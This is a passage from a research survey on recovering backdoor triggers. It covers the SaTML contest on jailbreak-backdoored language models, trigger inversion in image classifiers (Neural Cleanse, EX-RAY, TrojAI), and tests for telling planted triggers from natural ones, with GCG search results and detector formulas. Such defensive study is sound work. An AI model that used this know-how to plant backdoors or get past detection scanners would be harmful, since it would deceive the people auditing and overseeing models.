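The score drops to zero when it includes four-word runs, unless the scorer uses one of the common adjustments for zero counts. A team could submit about 20 strings for each target, and recall keeps only the best match, so a few lucky phrases can raise it considerably. Maloyan and colleagues estimate that sentences sampled at random from text resembling the known triggers would have a recall of 14 to 17%.

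### Near-perfect effect, chance-level recall

Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the winning team and for five published search methods, all of which use the model's gradients to build a prompt. The last column is the average that decided the ranking.

| Method | Recall | REASR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 | 0.079 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 | 0.086 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
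| GCG | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.089 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 | 0.218 |
| GCG as tuned by the winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 | 0.577 |

Straznickas and colleagues, who won the track for the smaller model, made it produce nearly every target, but their recall was no better than random sentences would get. They report that no participant identified the planted triggers and that nobody's recall passed 17%. Their strings forced all of the targets on their own hardware, but the official figures were 97% and 98% because of rounding differences when the organisers ran the model with different batch sizes.

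Recall in the table does little to separate successful methods from unsuccessful ones. UAT almost never forced a target, yet it reached a recall of 0.131, more than three-quarters of the winner's figure. On recall alone, the six methods look roughly alike.

The average has a different weakness. Most entrants got REASR close to 100%, so the order among the strongest teams depended on small differences in REASR and on a recall score that luck could move by a few points. The winning entry was also shaped to fit the scoring. Maloyan and colleagues describe a filter that threw out strings too similar to one another, which gave the remaining 20 a better chance of overlapping with a planted trigger. Still, the rule strongly rewarded real recovery. A team that submitted the planted triggers themselves would have scored close to 1, but no team did, and the winner scored 0.577.

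Forcing a target took little computation by comparison. Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time for one target from 120 seconds to 17 on a single graphics processor by tuning GCG's settings. Separately, they improved the search by focusing it on whichever token of the target was least likely. They also tried several changes to the objective to favour the planted triggers over other strings, but none worked. They had advantages that a real auditor would lack, including the exact list of bad outputs, 200 known triggers and the model from before the poisoning.

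### How tightly a trigger is planted

Straznickas and colleagues also measured something that neither half of the score captures, which is whether the planted trigger is the best string in its own neighbourhood. A planted trigger counted as a local optimum if GCG, started there, found no single-token change that made the target more probable. The organisers had released one model for development and another for the final test, and the results for the smaller versions were very different:

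| Model | Planted triggers that were local optima | Reduction in loss after 50 steps from the planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 5.5% | 70% |
| Final | 33% | 30% |

The loss is the negative log-probability of the target, so a 70% reduction means the search quickly found strings that forced the output much more reliably than the trigger the organisers had trained in. Straznickas and colleagues call the final model's triggers "tighter" and connect this with the organisers' adversarial training against strings found by searches such as GCG. Targets were also harder to force on the final model than on the development model when the search began from a random starting point.

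However, drift away from the planted triggers can't fully explain the low recall. If a search had reached a planted sentence and then changed a token or two, the resulting string would still have kept most of the sentence's word runs, which would have raised its BLEU score. Recall at chance level suggests that the searches mostly ended at working strings that had never been close to a planted one.

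Organisers can use this test because they know where to start. Even for them it is imperfect, because each GCG step tries only a sample of the possible changes (512 here), so a trigger that appears to be a local optimum may have a better neighbour outside the sample. An auditor can't use the test to confirm that a recovered string was planted. A search stops where it can't find any improvement, so almost anything it returns will look like a local optimum, planted or not.

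Straznickas and colleagues also found that, in the final models, searching for a string that forced one target worked better when they started from the planted trigger for a completely different target than from random tokens or ordinary text. Sometimes the search needed only one to three steps. They speculate that the poisoning had created some kind of connected region joining the triggers. Their winning entry took advantage of this by starting from pools of known triggers and adding each new success to the pool.

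If that is right, many of the strings that worked in this contest were side-effect triggers. There is no obvious reason for an unpoisoned model to place a sentence about investing one token away from an unrelated shell command. Entrants had the original Pythia model and could have checked by running their strings on it, but neither Maloyan and colleagues nor Straznickas and colleagues sort the strings this way. Some of the strings may well have worked on the original model, because GCG can often force a chosen text from a model that has no backdoor.

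### Ranking the SaTML teams by recovery

The SaTML organisers published every submitted string, so anyone can rescore the contest by how well the strings match the planted triggers. Under the strictest rule, which gives one point for each exact match, Krystof Mitka scores one point and the other eleven teams score none. Partial credit gives a more informative ranking. The table shows what the five highest-placed teams' submissions had in common with the planted triggers, judged by eye from the printed strings. It omits the first model because no team submitted anything recognisably similar to its trigger.

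| Team | Place by effect | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TML | 1 | Long run of punctuation | `L4bb` | Nothing | `Global` and `IsReal` |
| Krystof Mitka | 2 | Long run of punctuation | `bb` | Exact | All but the `!` |
| Cod | 3 | Short run of punctuation | `bb` | Nothing | Nothing |
| Yuri Barbashov | 4 | Short run of punctuation | Nothing | `ILo` | Nothing |
| A_struggling_day | 5 | Almost nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

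Ranking teams by trigger recovery instead of effect moves Krystof Mitka up to first and TML down to second. Cod and Yuri Barbashov are too close to separate. A_struggling_day loses the most, because it came fifth by effect and beat a planted trigger but recovered almost nothing of any trigger. Most of the order stays the same, which is a little surprising given the results on the fourth model. Near variants of the triggers scored well on the second, third and fifth models, so teams that found pieces of those triggers were rewarded under both rules.

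A different rule for partial credit could change some of these places. `GlobalactlyidesIsReal` contains twelve of the twenty characters in `GlobalWarmingIsReal!`, in two separate pieces, and a rule based on the longest unbroken run would credit only six. Someone also has to decide whether `ILo` is a fragment of the trigger or a coincidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that quite small fragments can set off a backdoor in other poisoned models, so a fragment that matches little of the trigger may still be enough to expose the backdoor.

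Human judgement also made a difference. For the fifth model, Krystof Mitka's method found only `W`, `arm`, `Is` and `Real`. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English, so the team guessed that `Global` and `ing` would complete the phrase. The resulting string scored 0.2 points below the planted trigger. The score doesn't show whether people guessed part of a string from its meaning or a search assembled it without using meaning.

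### What each rule is good for

Scoring by effect suits a developer who wants to know how badly a model can be made to behave. That developer should care more about TML's string on the fourth model than about `ILoveAppleJuice`, because TML's string does more harm and an attacker could find it too. An effect score also requires no knowledge of the planted trigger, so an auditor can calculate it for a suspect model. But a good score is not evidence that the string came from an attacker. In a forensic contest, the winner's entries for two of the models would have been wrong. Its string on the fourth model was not planted, and its string on the first had nothing in common with the real trigger.

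Scoring by identity suits the development of recovery methods, because it shows which of them would find an attacker's string. It works only on models that somebody poisoned on purpose. It also undervalues findings that matter for safety, since a side-effect trigger earns nothing however dangerous it is. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) describes an earlier contest that used only this approach, marking reconstructed triggers against held-out true ones. Organisers who use a soft measure such as BLEU need to publish what random guesses would score, because otherwise readers could mistake a recall of 17% for modest progress.

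Averaging REASR and recall hides how a team did on each. A team with a REASR of 1 and a recall of 0.16 gets 0.58, the same as a hypothetical team that recovered 58% of every trigger and forced 58% of every target, though these would be very different achievements. Reporting both numbers would take no extra work. Neither contest reported the effect of each string on a clean model, which would have been just as useful.

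Later contests have mostly continued to emphasise a string's effect. *MLRC-Bench* (2025), a collection of research tasks for AI agents, includes the trigger-recovery task from a NeurIPS 2024 competition on the safety of language models and agents. Entrants had to recover triggers that made code-writing models produce malicious code. They practised on a model with five known pairs, then worked on models with tens of secret pairs, using at most ten tokens for each trigger. The organisers again measured both recall and REASR. VIPL (2025), the laboratory whose team came first, calls REASR a core metric in its announcement of the result and reports a lead of 12.1% on it. The announcement gives no recall figure, so readers can't tell from it whether the winners found any of the planted triggers.

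Other competitions avoid the problem of unplanted strings by scoring defences rather than identified triggers. In the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, entrants receive compromised models with no clean reference and submit corrected outputs. The organisers score how often the attack still succeeds and how well the model still performs its normal tasks. These scores can't show whether a defence removed the backdoor or only suppressed it on the test inputs.

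By contrast, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, from the security company Vulcora, offers seven small models derived from the same base. One is a demonstration, five are decoys and one contains an undeclared trigger. The company published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before launch, so it cannot change the answer later to fit or exclude an entry. The decoys also make model-level false positives visible, which the SaTML and Trojan Detection contests did not do. An entrant produces such a false positive by finding a working string in a decoy.

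Researchers outside the contests have begun to report separately how well a string works and whether it recovers the planted trigger. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred poisoned models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. GCG found jailbreaks that worked but recovered 0% of the planted triggers. When the team changed the search to also reward strings for rotating the model's internal refusal direction, the strings became more effective, but recovery stayed at 0%. A third method, which ranks tokens partly by how sharply they disturb the weights responsible for refusal, recovered 42%.

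Hughes and colleagues also tested 12,000 random vocabulary tokens one at a time, along with a list of likely triggers, and ranked them all by attack success rate. In most models the planted trigger had a high rate, but so did many tokens that nobody had planted. In Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only around the middle. If the SaTML rule had applied to that model, a team that submitted the exact trigger would have lost to any team that submitted one of the many tokens ranked above it.

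## Why did reversed triggers in image classifiers not match the planted ones?

Researchers had seen the same mismatch years earlier in image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign". To plant a backdoor, an attacker stamps a pattern on some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen target label. The trained classifier then gives that label to any picture with the pattern on it. Trigger inversion on such a model usually finds a pattern that works, called a reversed trigger, but this pattern often differs from the planted one. The same search also finds working patterns in clean classifiers.

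### Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch

A planted trigger should be small so that people are less likely to notice it, yet it has to make the classifier assign the target label to any image. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect backdoors. Making a clean classifier label every other sign as a stop sign should take a large change to the pixels, so if a small patch is enough, someone has probably trained a backdoor into the classifier.

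To test one label $y_t$, the method searches for a patch with two parts. The pattern $\Delta$ gives the colours, and the mask $m$ gives, for each pixel, how far the pattern replaces the original, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Stamping the patch on an image $x$ produces

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta$$

and the search solves, over a set of clean images,

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

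Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ measures how far its answer is from $y_t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced. The method adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it runs so that the patch shrinks while still sending more than 99% of the images to $y_t$.

It repeats this for every label, so a classifier that knows 43 traffic signs yields 43 patches. Then it looks for a patch that is much smaller than the rest, using an anomaly index:

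$$\text{index} = \frac{|\text{size} - \text{median size}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The method flags a label if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose the patches for ten labels have sizes 12, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 90 (invented numbers). The median is 71 and the MAD is 7, so the smallest patch has an index of 59/10.4, or about 5.7, and the method flags its label. If the 60 were 48 instead, the median and MAD would stay the same, but that label's index would rise to about 2.2 and the method would flag it too. This can happen without any tampering if one class is somewhat easier to reach than the others.

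Wang and colleagues tested six poisoned classifiers and their clean counterparts, and found that every poisoned model had an index above 3 and every clean one was below 2. In the poisoned models, the method also flagged labels that no attacker had targeted, including 23 of the 1,283 labels in a face-recognition model and one label in another model. They did not consider this a serious problem, because those labels are easier to attack and the owner may want to know. For someone trying to recover the attacker's trigger, though, each of these 24 patches is a false positive, like a string that triggers the behavior but was not planted.

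### Reversed patches beside planted ones

Wang and colleagues attacked four of the six models with BadNets, which poisons the training data, using a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The other two models came from the inventors of Trojan Attack, an attack whose trigger is designed to strongly excite chosen neurons. Sizes in the table are sums of mask values.

| Classifier | Attack | Planted size | Reversed size | Position of the reversed patch |
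|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | BadNets | 16 | 12.0 | Same |
| Traffic signs | BadNets | 16 | 14.7 | Same |
| Faces from YouTube | BadNets | 25 | 22.8 | Same |
| Faces of public figures | BadNets | 576 | 171.1 | Same |
| Faces, square trigger | Trojan Attack | 3,481 | 311.2 | Different |
| Faces, watermark trigger | Trojan Attack | 3,598 | 574.2 | Different |

The reversed BadNets patches closely resembled the planted square. They were in the same corner, but on colour images many of their pixels were not white. Wang and colleagues call the fourth patch slightly smaller than the original, but by their figures it kept only 30% of the area. The two reversed Trojan Attack patches looked nothing like the planted triggers and were 11 and 6 times smaller. All six reversed patches succeeded on more than 97.5% of images, at least as often as the planted ones.

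The reversed triggers differed from the planted ones partly because the search penalises size and so drops every pixel that the classifier doesn't need. The classifier may also never have learned the exact shape and colour of the square, so a slightly different patch works better than the real one. Similarly, in the Trojan Detection Challenge for language models, searches that started at a planted trigger drifted away from it. For the Trojan Attack models, Wang and colleagues add that planting a trigger through chosen neurons also affects other neurons, which leaves the model open to a wider range of triggers.

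Neural Cleanse checked whether the reversed patches used the same backdoor as the planted triggers by measuring the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that mattered most for the backdoor. Images with either a reversed patch or a planted trigger activated these neurons far more than clean images did. In the BadNets models, the reversed patches had 74 to 89% of the planted trigger's effect on these neurons. In the two Trojan Attack models, they had only about half, but still worked almost every time. A patch only has to push an image across the boundary into the target label, and the planted triggers in those two models pushed images well past it.

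Some reversed patches do not come from poisoning. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a patch from Neural Cleanse that works almost perfectly for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method returned a patch that looks like an airplane and makes the classifier output "airplane", which is arguably the correct label.

### Alternative triggers that beat the original

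Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), unlike Wang and colleagues, asked in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* whether an outsider with a copy of the classifier, but without the trigger or the training data, could take control of it.

Faint noise easily fools ordinary classifiers, so a direct search for a trigger tends to return noise that a person can learn little from. The team therefore built a version of the poisoned classifier that is harder to fool. It adds random noise to an image many times, cleans up each copy with a denoising network and takes the most common answer. Only large, visible changes fool this version. When the team computed such changes without choosing a target label, dense spots of colour appeared in the altered images, far more than with clean classifiers. A person then made a new trigger by either cutting out one of these spots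 or filling a 30-by-30-pixel square with its main colour.

The team did this for six classifiers of ImageNet photographs, poisoned in three ways. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Poisoning method | Two classes: planted | Two classes: alternative | Five classes: planted | Five classes: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.6% | 98.8% | 72.6% | 89.2% |
| Hidden trigger | 94.0% | 99.8% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
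| Clean label | 90.0% | 93.8% | 59.0% | 67.9% |

The alternative trigger worked better than the planted one all six times. The comparison is a little uneven, because a person could make several patches and the 89.2% is the result for the best one. The test sets were also small, with 50 images for the two-class models and 200 for the others. Most importantly, the planted triggers in the five-class models were weak. Wang and colleagues' planted triggers worked at least 97% of the time, which leaves little room for an alternative to do better.

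The new triggers were sometimes near variants of the planted pattern, since their colours often came from it. In one test, the team planted a black-and-white pattern in a classifier that had to recognise pandas, so that the pattern's colours would not stand out. Two noisy-looking patches that did not resemble it succeeded 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the planted pattern.

Sun and colleagues also ran the same procedure on clean classifiers, a control missing from the language-model contests, and the resulting patches caused few errors. In a separate study, patches that computer science volunteers built with the team's tool flipped 97% of images on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones. These patches are side-effect triggers, or near variants, and they work because of the poisoning.

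Triggers that differ from the planted ones may be so easy to find because of how the models were trained. The BadNets and hidden-trigger models started as networks trained on clean data, and only their last layer was retrained on the poisoned images. That layer weighs features that the earlier layers already detect, so the poisoning could not create new ones. If the backdoor links some of these existing features to the label "airplane", any patch that activates the same features should trigger it. The same may apply to chat models when an attacker poisons only the last stages of training.

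### Backdoors in models that nobody poisoned

Sun and colleagues' patches did not work on their clean classifiers, but a more intensive search can find triggers that fool clean classifiers too. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) took 20 published backdoor attacks as templates and tested whether changes of the same form, and no larger, would work on models that nobody had poisoned. They downloaded 56 such models: 40 image classifiers, 14 text models and two that analyse program code.

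They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted triggers found far fewer on the same models. Neural Cleanse found 24, DualTanh found 65, and ABS, which probes individual neurons to guess the target label, found 53. All of these were simple patches. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, reports the same 315 backdoors but in 54 models.

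Some of these natural triggers are strong. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made a standard ImageNet classifier give the same label to 93.8% of 50,000 test images. The planted patch that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped a sentiment classifier's output on 90% of the test set.

The success rate depended heavily on the form of the attack. The rates are averages over 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers, where a random guess would hit the target 10% of the time. For each classifier, Tao and colleagues tried five or six target labels and reported the highest rate.

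| Form of the trigger | Average success on clean models |
|---|---|
| Half of another picture mixed in (composite) | 99.95% |
| Faint noise over the whole image (invisible) | 95.5% |
| Small fixed patch | 88.3% |
| Patch that changes and moves with the image (dynamic) | 83.6% |
| Photo filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping of lines (WaNet) | 31.5% |

Only the warping attack had no real natural counterpart. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the attack being so specific, since such twists do not occur in real photographs.

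The importance of the total of 315 depends on what counts as a backdoor. Tao and colleagues require that a person would still give the altered image its original label. They can't compute that judgement, so they limit the size of the change instead. The composite attack replaces half the picture, and many people would also hesitate to label a car that is half airplane, so the small patches are much better evidence of backdoors.

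Researchers trace most natural backdoors to the training data. When they tuned triggers on three CIFAR-10 classifiers and tried them on five others with different designs, most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. The classifiers were trained on the same photographs and had apparently learned the same shortcuts. Jailbreak suffixes tuned on one chat model can also work on another, and overlapping training data may be part of the reason.

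### EX-RAY compares the features

If clean models have small natural triggers, a test based on trigger size will wrongly flag some of them. TrojAI, a competition run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, showed how common this problem can be. In each round, teams received a large set of models and had to say which were poisoned. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen et al., 2021) reports that in the second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. Many of the classes were signs that differed only in a small central symbol, so a patch resembling one sign's symbol was enough to make a model classify another sign as that one.

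Changing the size limit does not help. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner has to allow large patches to find the large polygons. When Liu and colleagues let ABS use up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

EX-RAY judges a patch by which features it changes instead of by its size. A small patch showing a junco's eye and beak made a clean ImageNet classifier label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. That patch is made of the features that distinguish juncos from hummingbirds, unlike a planted trigger such as a purple polygon.

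The method has to find the features that separate two groups of images. It splits the classifier at a hidden layer, writing $g$ for the part before the layer and $h$ for the part after it. Each image then has a list of feature values $g(x)$. For an image $x_V$ from the victim class $V$ and an image $x_T$ from the target class $T$, EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask $M$ that makes both of these true:

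$$h\big(g(x_V)\cdot M + g(x_T)\cdot(1-M)\big) = V$$

$$h\big(g(x_V)\cdot(1-M) + g(x_T)\cdot M\big) = T$$

So swapping the features that $M$ marks swaps the two answers. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the later conference version, illustrates this with faces. A mask might swap two people's noses completely, blend their mouths half and half, and leave their eyes alone. The swap must work in both directions because a patch can also work by hiding what is typical of the victim class, which copying features in only one direction would miss.

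EX-RAY computes one mask, $M_1$, between clean victim and target images, and another, $M_2$, between victim images with and without the reversed trigger. It calls the trigger natural if

$$\text{sum}\big(\min(M_1, M_2)\big) > \beta \times \min\big(\text{sum}(M_1), \text{sum}(M_2)\big)$$

The left side measures how much the two masks overlap, and the right side is a fraction $\beta$ of the smaller mask's size. EX-RAY tunes $\beta$ on models known to be clean or backdoored. If every reversed trigger in a model is natural, EX-RAY classifies the model as clean.

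Here is an invented example with five features:

| Feature | $M_1$: hummingbird and junco | $M_2$: beak patch | $M_2$: purple polygon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eye | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wing colour | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Straight edges | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Purple | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The beak patch overlaps with $M_1$ by 1.5, which is 100% of the smaller mask. The polygon overlaps by 0.25, or 14%. With any $\beta$ between 14% and 100%, EX-RAY classifies the beak patch as natural and the polygon as planted. It also classifies a trigger as natural if each mask swaps the answers for the other mask's pair of image groups at least 80% of the time.

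The table shows what happened when Liu and colleagues added EX-RAY to ABS, for triggers in the form of polygons.

| TrojAI round | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Poisoned models caught, ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| 3 | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| 4 | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |

In round 2, adding EX-RAY to ABS cut model-level false positives by 91%, but EX-RAY also dismissed the planted triggers in 56 poisoned models as natural. Adding it to Neural Cleanse instead reduced the number of clean models flagged in round 2 from 332 to 73, but the number of poisoned models caught fell from 180 to 127 of 252. The gain held on test models whose status only the organisers knew. ABS with EX-RAY placed first in rounds 2 and 4 and second in round 3.

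Liu and colleagues describe a false alarm and a missed backdoor. In a clean model, two classes were so alike that almost any disturbance turned one into the other, so the patch did not need to contain the features that separate them. EX-RAY therefore found little overlap between the patch and those features, and kept the false alarm. In a poisoned model, the victim and target signs differed mainly in having red or white borders, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY classified the polygon as a natural feature and cleared the model.

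An attacker could produce the second error on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to represent images with the trigger internally like images of the target class. EX-RAY still caught it, but at the strongest attack setting that kept the classifier usable, it also flagged 65% of clean models. The classifier's accuracy at that setting was seven points below the 89% it had at the weakest setting. EX-RAY identifies planted triggers only if attackers choose features that don't belong to the target class, because its rule depends on what a trigger is made of. Some theoretical work holds that there is no general difference between a trigger and a feature.

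The difference between planted and natural triggers also affects repair. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five poisoned classifiers to ignore their reversed triggers. Afterwards, the smallest working trigger was on average five times as large as before in the poisoned models and 2.3 times as large in the clean ones. The clean models also lost more accuracy. Tao and colleagues used stronger retraining, which cut the success of natural patches on one classifier from 95% to 27% and lowered its accuracy by two points, but left the success of the composite attack at 100%.

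### Natural triggers across twelve rounds of TrojAI

Analysts in the TrojAI programme later examined how often the competing teams mistook clean models for backdoored ones. They took each team's best entry for each round and counted the clean test models that at least half the teams misjudged. Across twelve rounds, some of which did not involve images, there were 126 such models out of 1,730, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5. Many scanners raised false alarms in round 2, but the best entries rarely agreed on the same model, and only 2 of the 72 clean test models met the threshold.

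The analysts then looked for what the 126 misjudged models had in common. In several rounds, these models had gone through heavier adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately disturbed inputs to make it more robust. This is unexpected, since Liu and colleagues say that IARPA introduced adversarial training in round 3 to suppress natural triggers. In round 5, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset out of eleven, a set of Amazon grocery reviews. None of these patterns held in every round, and many scanners may misjudge a model that has no natural trigger but is unusual in some other way.

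So the analysts searched for natural triggers directly, in the traffic-sign classifiers of round 11. The planted triggers in that round were either polygons on the sign or photo filters over the whole image. The analysts optimised patches of three sizes, placed on the sign or in a corner of the background, to make the classifier give one type of sign a wrong label. They ran each search five times per model from different random starts.

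Large patches worked well on both clean and poisoned models. The analysts suggest that a large enough patch in the background becomes the main sign in the picture. Small patches on the sign, which match the form of the planted polygons, were more informative. Their success rates had no long upper tail on clean models but exceeded 80% on some poisoned ones. In those cases, the search had often rediscovered the backdoor. When the starting label had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches led to that trigger's target label. When it had none, 18% led to a label that some planted trigger targeted. Most of the rediscovered patches also looked like the originals. One small patch on the sign reproduced the effect of a photo filter.

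Once the analysts removed the patches that shared a starting or target label with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models looked alike. None of the remaining small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the organisers had built the planted triggers to work nearly every time. The patch's content also mattered. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Plain black patches occasionally did better, but the optimised patches always did best.

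The analysts concluded that natural triggers had not distorted the contest's scores and that planted triggers were a different class of attack, while Tao and colleagues consider the two equally dangerous. The evidence is not directly comparable, because the round 11 models had undergone adversarial training and were tested with only five searches from a randomly chosen label. Tao and colleagues used ordinary models, tried several target labels and kept the best result. Their ImageNet patch, which works on 93.8% of images, shows that a natural trigger can be nearly as strong as a planted one, but in round 11, success above 80% was a good sign that a small patch had activated a backdoor.

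Some natural vulnerabilities are not patches, so a search for small patches would miss them. In another study, analysts trained a classifier on over a million satellite images and checked whether its errors depended on conditions such as the time of day or cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from the rate at other times by 14 standard errors. The analysts had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, which inflates the figure, but chance alone would not produce one that large.

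### Assumptions about what the trigger looks like

Later work on inversion has tried to get closer to the real trigger. Sun (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, writes the general problem as

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\big[L(f_b(\phi(x)), y_t)\big] + R(m,p)$$

where $f_b$ is the poisoned classifier, $S$ is a set of clean images, $\phi$ is the way the trigger alters an image and $R$ is a penalty on the mask $m$ and pattern $p$. In Neural Cleanse, $\phi$ stamps a patch and $R$ is its size. Most of the later methods, Sun notes, redesign $R$ or $\phi$. Sun's own aim is to recover the trigger from as few clean images as possible.

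Both $\phi$ and $R$ are assumptions about the attacker. If they are right, the reversed trigger can closely resemble the planted one. Tao and colleagues checked their detectors on models poisoned with known attacks, using the form of change that suited each attack, and most of the reversed triggers resembled the planted ones. Those for the composite and invisible attacks looked different but still succeeded up to 100% of the time, so an auditor could not have detected the mismatch from the success rate. An auditor who guesses the wrong form can get a patch that works perfectly but looks nothing like the attacker's, as Wang and colleagues did with the Trojan Attack models.

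A trigger's form is harder to guess in language models. An auditor can reasonably assume that an image trigger is small and in one place. The closest equivalent for text is to assume that the trigger is short or reads like ordinary language, but the planted triggers in the SaTML contest included both readable phrases and strings of punctuation.

### Where the parallel with chat models breaks down

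Much of the work on image classifiers also applies to language models. Clean models of both kinds have natural triggers that often transfer between models. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter found alternative patches that beat the original triggers in all six of their classifiers, and these closely resemble the string that outscored `ILoveAppleJuice`.

The tests carry over less well. Neural Cleanse needs many labels because it compares the patch for each label with the patches for the other labels. A jailbreak backdoor has only one hidden behaviour, to stop refusing, so there is nothing inside the model to compare it with. The comparison would have to come from another, clean model, for example by measuring how long a string must be to jailbreak it.

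EX-RAY would have a different problem with a chat model. The victim class would be harmful requests, which the model refuses, and the target class would be harmless ones, which it answers. Natural suffixes and planted triggers can both make a harmful request look harmless inside the model, which would change the features that separate the two classes. EX-RAY's rule could then classify both as natural.

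The other main difference is the strength of the planted trigger. In round 11 the planted trigger stayed well ahead of any natural one, while on the fourth SaTML model two unplanted strings beat the planted one. This strength probably matters more than whether the model handles images or text, since the weakly planted triggers in the five-class ImageNet models were also beaten. The success metric matters too. A natural patch can match but not beat a planted patch that works on 100% of images, whereas the SaTML contest's harmfulness scores leave room for a string to do better than a trigger that already works every time. The metric can't explain every case, though, because attack success rate also has a ceiling, and the planted trigger in Hughes and colleagues' Qwen3-4B ranked only around the middle on it.

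## Can a recovered string be classified by how the model responds to it?

An auditor who has found a working string can test it further by changing a few characters, adding a sentence after it or running it on another model. Researchers have proposed several tests of this kind, each based on a guess about how planted triggers and unplanted strings differ. Most of the evidence comes from backdoors that make a model write one fixed text or pick one fixed label. The tests often work poorly on triggers that switch off refusals, because these have no single output to look for.

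### Readability and perplexity

The cheapest clue is the string itself. An attacker might pick an ordinary phrase to avoid notice, while a computer search usually returns gibberish. If so, a planted trigger should have low perplexity and a natural suffix high perplexity. For a string of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

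If the model gives each token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. At one in 50,000 it is 50,000.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, tried this clue on triggers they had planted themselves. (They are not the Li and colleagues who cut triggers into ten pieces.) They used ONION, a filter that looks for words that raise a prompt's perplexity. It caught the trigger "mb" but missed "Tell me seriously", although both were planted. All four combinations of origin and readability occur:

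| | Planted | Not planted |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | "Tell me seriously", `ILoveAppleJuice` | Fluent attacks written by a second language model |
| Unreadable | "mb", a run of digits and punctuation | GCG suffixes, most SaTML entries |

In the SaTML contest, the first model's planted trigger was `CalatheaOrnata`, but one team submitted `GributesEfficientPhonograph`, which also had a strong effect. The only reason to prefer the planted string would have been recognising it as the name of a houseplant.

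A search can also favor fluent text. GBDA, one of the methods that Maloyan and colleagues tested, adds two penalties to its attack objective. One grows as the string becomes less probable under a language model, and the other grows as the altered text differs more in meaning from the original. Raising the weight on the first penalty makes the strings more readable but usually less effective.

How a string looks therefore depends partly on the search that found it. An auditor should expect gibberish from a search with no preference for fluency, whether or not the model is poisoned. An English phrase from the same search would be better evidence of a planted trigger. But many searches favour English. Li, Yang and colleagues restricted theirs to about 58,000 English-text tokens of the more than 150,000 in the vocabulary of Qwen3, the Chinese open model they tested.

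### Altering the string or adding text after it

*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that alters each candidate string and checks whether its effect survives. They reasoned that poisoning makes a trigger robust to such changes, while a string that works by accident depends on its exact tokens.

Two earlier stages supply the candidates. The scanner first gives the suspect model and a clean Llama 2 the same start marker and keeps the 600 tokens whose probabilities rise most in the suspect model. It then has the suspect model write 16-token sequences starting from these tokens. It keeps a sequence if the model gave each of at least five consecutive tokens a probability of 0.9 or more, because a model that has memorised a trigger and its fixed reply writes them out with near certainty.

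Models also memorise harmless text, so the third stage, verification, alters every candidate in two ways. Small changes switch the case of the letters or insert one of seven special characters, turning "The Ice" into "The!Ice". Large changes add a short instruction that should leave the meaning alone, such as "Be concise" or "Reply in English". For $P$ altered versions, each tried with $C$ different opening tokens, the scanner counts how often the most common response $r$ occurs:

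$$\text{activation fraction} = \frac{\text{freq}(r)}{P \times C}$$

With 10 versions and 5 openings, there are 50 combinations, so a response that comes back 40 times gives a fraction of 0.8. A model's score is the highest fraction among its candidates.

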